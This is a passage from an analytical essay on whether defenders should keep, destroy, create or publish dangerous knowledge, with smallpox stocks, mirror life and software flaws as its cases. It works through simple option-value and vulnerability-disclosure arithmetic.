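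The better argument for keeping the smallpox stocks is that synthesis makes an outbreak more likely whether or not the stocks are destroyed, so drugs and tests matter more. But if the stocks were gone, defenders might also be able to synthesize the virus in an emergency. WHO's advisers noted in 2021 that scientists in one country had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from its published sequence before the country had any cases. Defenders would first have to change WHO's rules, however, and the outbreak would be spreading while they worked.

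### The value of waiting

The Assembly's postponements have a rationale that economists call option value, the benefit of leaving a choice open until one knows more. Suppose a defender holds some dangerous information, and destroying it now is worth 0. Keeping it carries an expected harm of 2 in the first period and 10 afterward, from possible theft or accidents. The information has a 30 percent chance of proving to be worth 50, and the defender will find out at the end of the first period.

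Keeping the information forever is worth 0.3 × 50 − 12, or 3. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (50 − 10) − 2, or 10, because the defender gives up 2 at first and then keeps the information only if it proves useful.

This changes if the adversary copies everything in the first period. Destroying the defender's copy then prevents no further harm, so the defender loses the full 12 at once and waiting is worth only 3.

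| Choice | Ordinary adversary | Adversary who copies everything |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 0 | 0 |
| Keep forever | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, then destroy if useless | 10 | 3 |

In this example waiting still beats destroying the information now, but that depends on its 30 percent chance of proving useful. If the chance were only 10 percent, waiting would be worth 2 against the ordinary adversary and −7 against the one who copies everything. The defender should then destroy the information at once if they expect the adversary who copies everything, and wait if they expect the ordinary one.

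The value of destroying the information also depends on how easily the defender can recreate it. Suppose the defender destroys it now but can recreate it for 20 if it turns out to be useful. This is worth 0.3 × (50 − 10 − 20), or 6, which is less than the 10 that waiting is worth against the ordinary adversary but twice the 3 it is worth against the copier. If recreating it costs only 5, destroying it is worth 10.5, slightly more than waiting even against the ordinary adversary. Synthesis could make smallpox virus easy to recreate, but Fogbank took most of a decade to make again. The calculation assumes that the defender can find out whether the information is useful without having it, which is often untrue of research.

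One common reply to the objection that ignorance leaves a defender helpless is that a defender can delay destroying information and still respond to surprises. But delay is worth 10 only if the defender eventually destroys information that turns out to be useless. A defender who keeps it regardless gets 3, the same as one who never had a choice. The smallpox decisions show how hard it is to stop postponing. In 2011 the Assembly put off destroying the stocks, although the review it had asked for had found no essential purpose for them. Supporters of keeping the stocks can fairly reply that mpox and synthesis later gave the research new uses, which nobody could have counted on in 2011.

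### Not creating mirror life

With smallpox, the question is whether to give up something that already exists. With mirror life, some scientists want to make the choice before anyone creates it. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has created one, so there is no stock to steal or forgotten vial to find.

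In December 2024 a group of scientists published a 300-page report on the dangers of mirror bacteria. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* lists pandemics, crop losses and the collapse of ecosystems among them. Smaller mirror molecules could still be useful. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror proteins are promising as drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. A weaker immune response to a mirror bacterium would be worrying, because the body might not fight it off.

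Scientists disagree about how much research to give up. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

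*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules and thinks that a mirror organism "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu and others consider it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. The United Nations' scientific advisory board was more concerned in March 2026. It concluded that the ability to make mirror life is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, which is compatible with Zhu's view that a complete organism is still far off.

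Defensive research is the hardest part of the dispute. One immunologist complained that the warnings lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many existing drugs that might help (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the 2024 report, wants everyone to agree on how to proceed because an escaped mirror bacterium could devastate the world. Only experiments can settle how well immune systems and drugs would work against it, but the most direct experiment would need the bacterium itself. The conference statement has the same difficulty, because it makes permission to create the organism depend on evidence that researchers would have to get without creating it.

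*Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, 2026) addresses this "evidence dilemma" and sets out priorities for safe research. Researchers could, for instance, study how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. This is much safer than making a mirror organism, but it still carries some risk, because better ways of making mirror molecules could also help someone build one.

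Five scholars proposed in 2025 that researchers agree on points at which to pause and think. A reply in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, praises this as a procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it pays too little attention to people who would create mirror organisms to cause a catastrophe. Such people won't pause, but they may depend on techniques that legitimate researchers publish, so restraint by those researchers can still slow them down.

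If Zhu is right about how far off a mirror organism is, defenders would lose little for now by banning its construction, whereas banning all mirror molecules would mean giving up possible drugs and most of the evidence about immunity. The narrower ban seems better, provided that someone monitors how close researchers are to assembling an organism from its parts, though it isn't clear who would. Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026) summarizes an August study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that found no concerted effort to govern the field.

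### Software flaws and the case for publishing

Whether defenders should share a discovery, or even try to make it, depends partly on whether they or attackers can make better use of it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves, and it helps defenders if they can easily put a fix in place.

Software flaws often favor defenders on both counts. Attackers could probably find many of them unaided, and a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Other discoveries have no such quick fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete cure was to give up master keys. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build bombs but doesn't help its neighbor defend against them.

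Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security more often than publishing software flaws does. Attacks that use AI tend to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update can't fix. They considered only security, so openness might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

By 2026 both attackers and defenders could use AI models to find software flaws, but somebody still has to write, test and install each repair. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and a new model would help either side find them. A flaw is open to attack if attackers find it and the maintainers don't fix it in time.

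| Who has the model | Attackers find | Maintainers fix in time | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 20% | 8 |
| Maintainers only | 10% | 70% | 3 |
| Everyone | 40% | 70% | 12 |
| Everyone, but repairs are slow | 40% | 30% | 28 |

Withholding the model from everyone is better here than releasing it to everyone, but it leaves 5 more flaws open than giving the model only to the maintainers. If an adversary can steal the maintainers' copy, giving it only to them (the second row) has the same result as releasing it to everyone (the third row). Withholding it is then better unless the maintainers fix more than 80 percent of the flaws in time. Faster repairs can therefore make knowledge worth having even when the adversary is sure to get it too.

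Anthropic and OpenAI deny attackers a head start by withholding their codebreaking methods, but this also keeps other organizations from knowing which of their own systems are most exposed. The secrecy harms these organizations less than it might have, because they can switch to the newer encryption standards without learning what is wrong with the old ones.

### Custodians and safer defenses

A defender may not have to choose between knowing and not knowing if a trusted custodian can hold the dangerous material for everyone. The smallpox repositories work this way. WHO must approve each experiment with the live virus, and it inspects both laboratories every two years. A WHO team inspected the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction. Inspections are good evidence about accidents and ordinary theft, but they don't test whether a laboratory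 is secure against an adversary who can read the staff's minds. The vials found in 2014 were also outside this system, in a building that was not supposed to hold any virus.

Custodians protect objects better than they protect information. A mind reader could learn from a laboratory worker the door codes and where the freezer is, but someone would still have to carry the vial out past the guards. If the custodian is instead protecting the description of a software flaw, reading the custodian's mind is enough to obtain it.

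Defenses that need no dangerous knowledge avoid this problem. The smallpox vaccine is the best example, since a thief who broke into the factory would find only vaccinia, the milder related virus used to make it. In 2019 WHO estimated that the world had stockpiled 600 to 700 million doses. WHO held 2.8 million doses, and four countries had pledged to give it another 27 million. PHM doubts that the vaccine would reach people quickly or fairly in an outbreak, but secrecy about the virus would not solve either problem.

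Such a defense depends on having a safe substitute for the threat, and the substitute may not serve every purpose. Vaccinia is similar enough to the smallpox virus to make a vaccine from, but in 2018 most of WHO's advisers still wanted the real virus for developing drugs.
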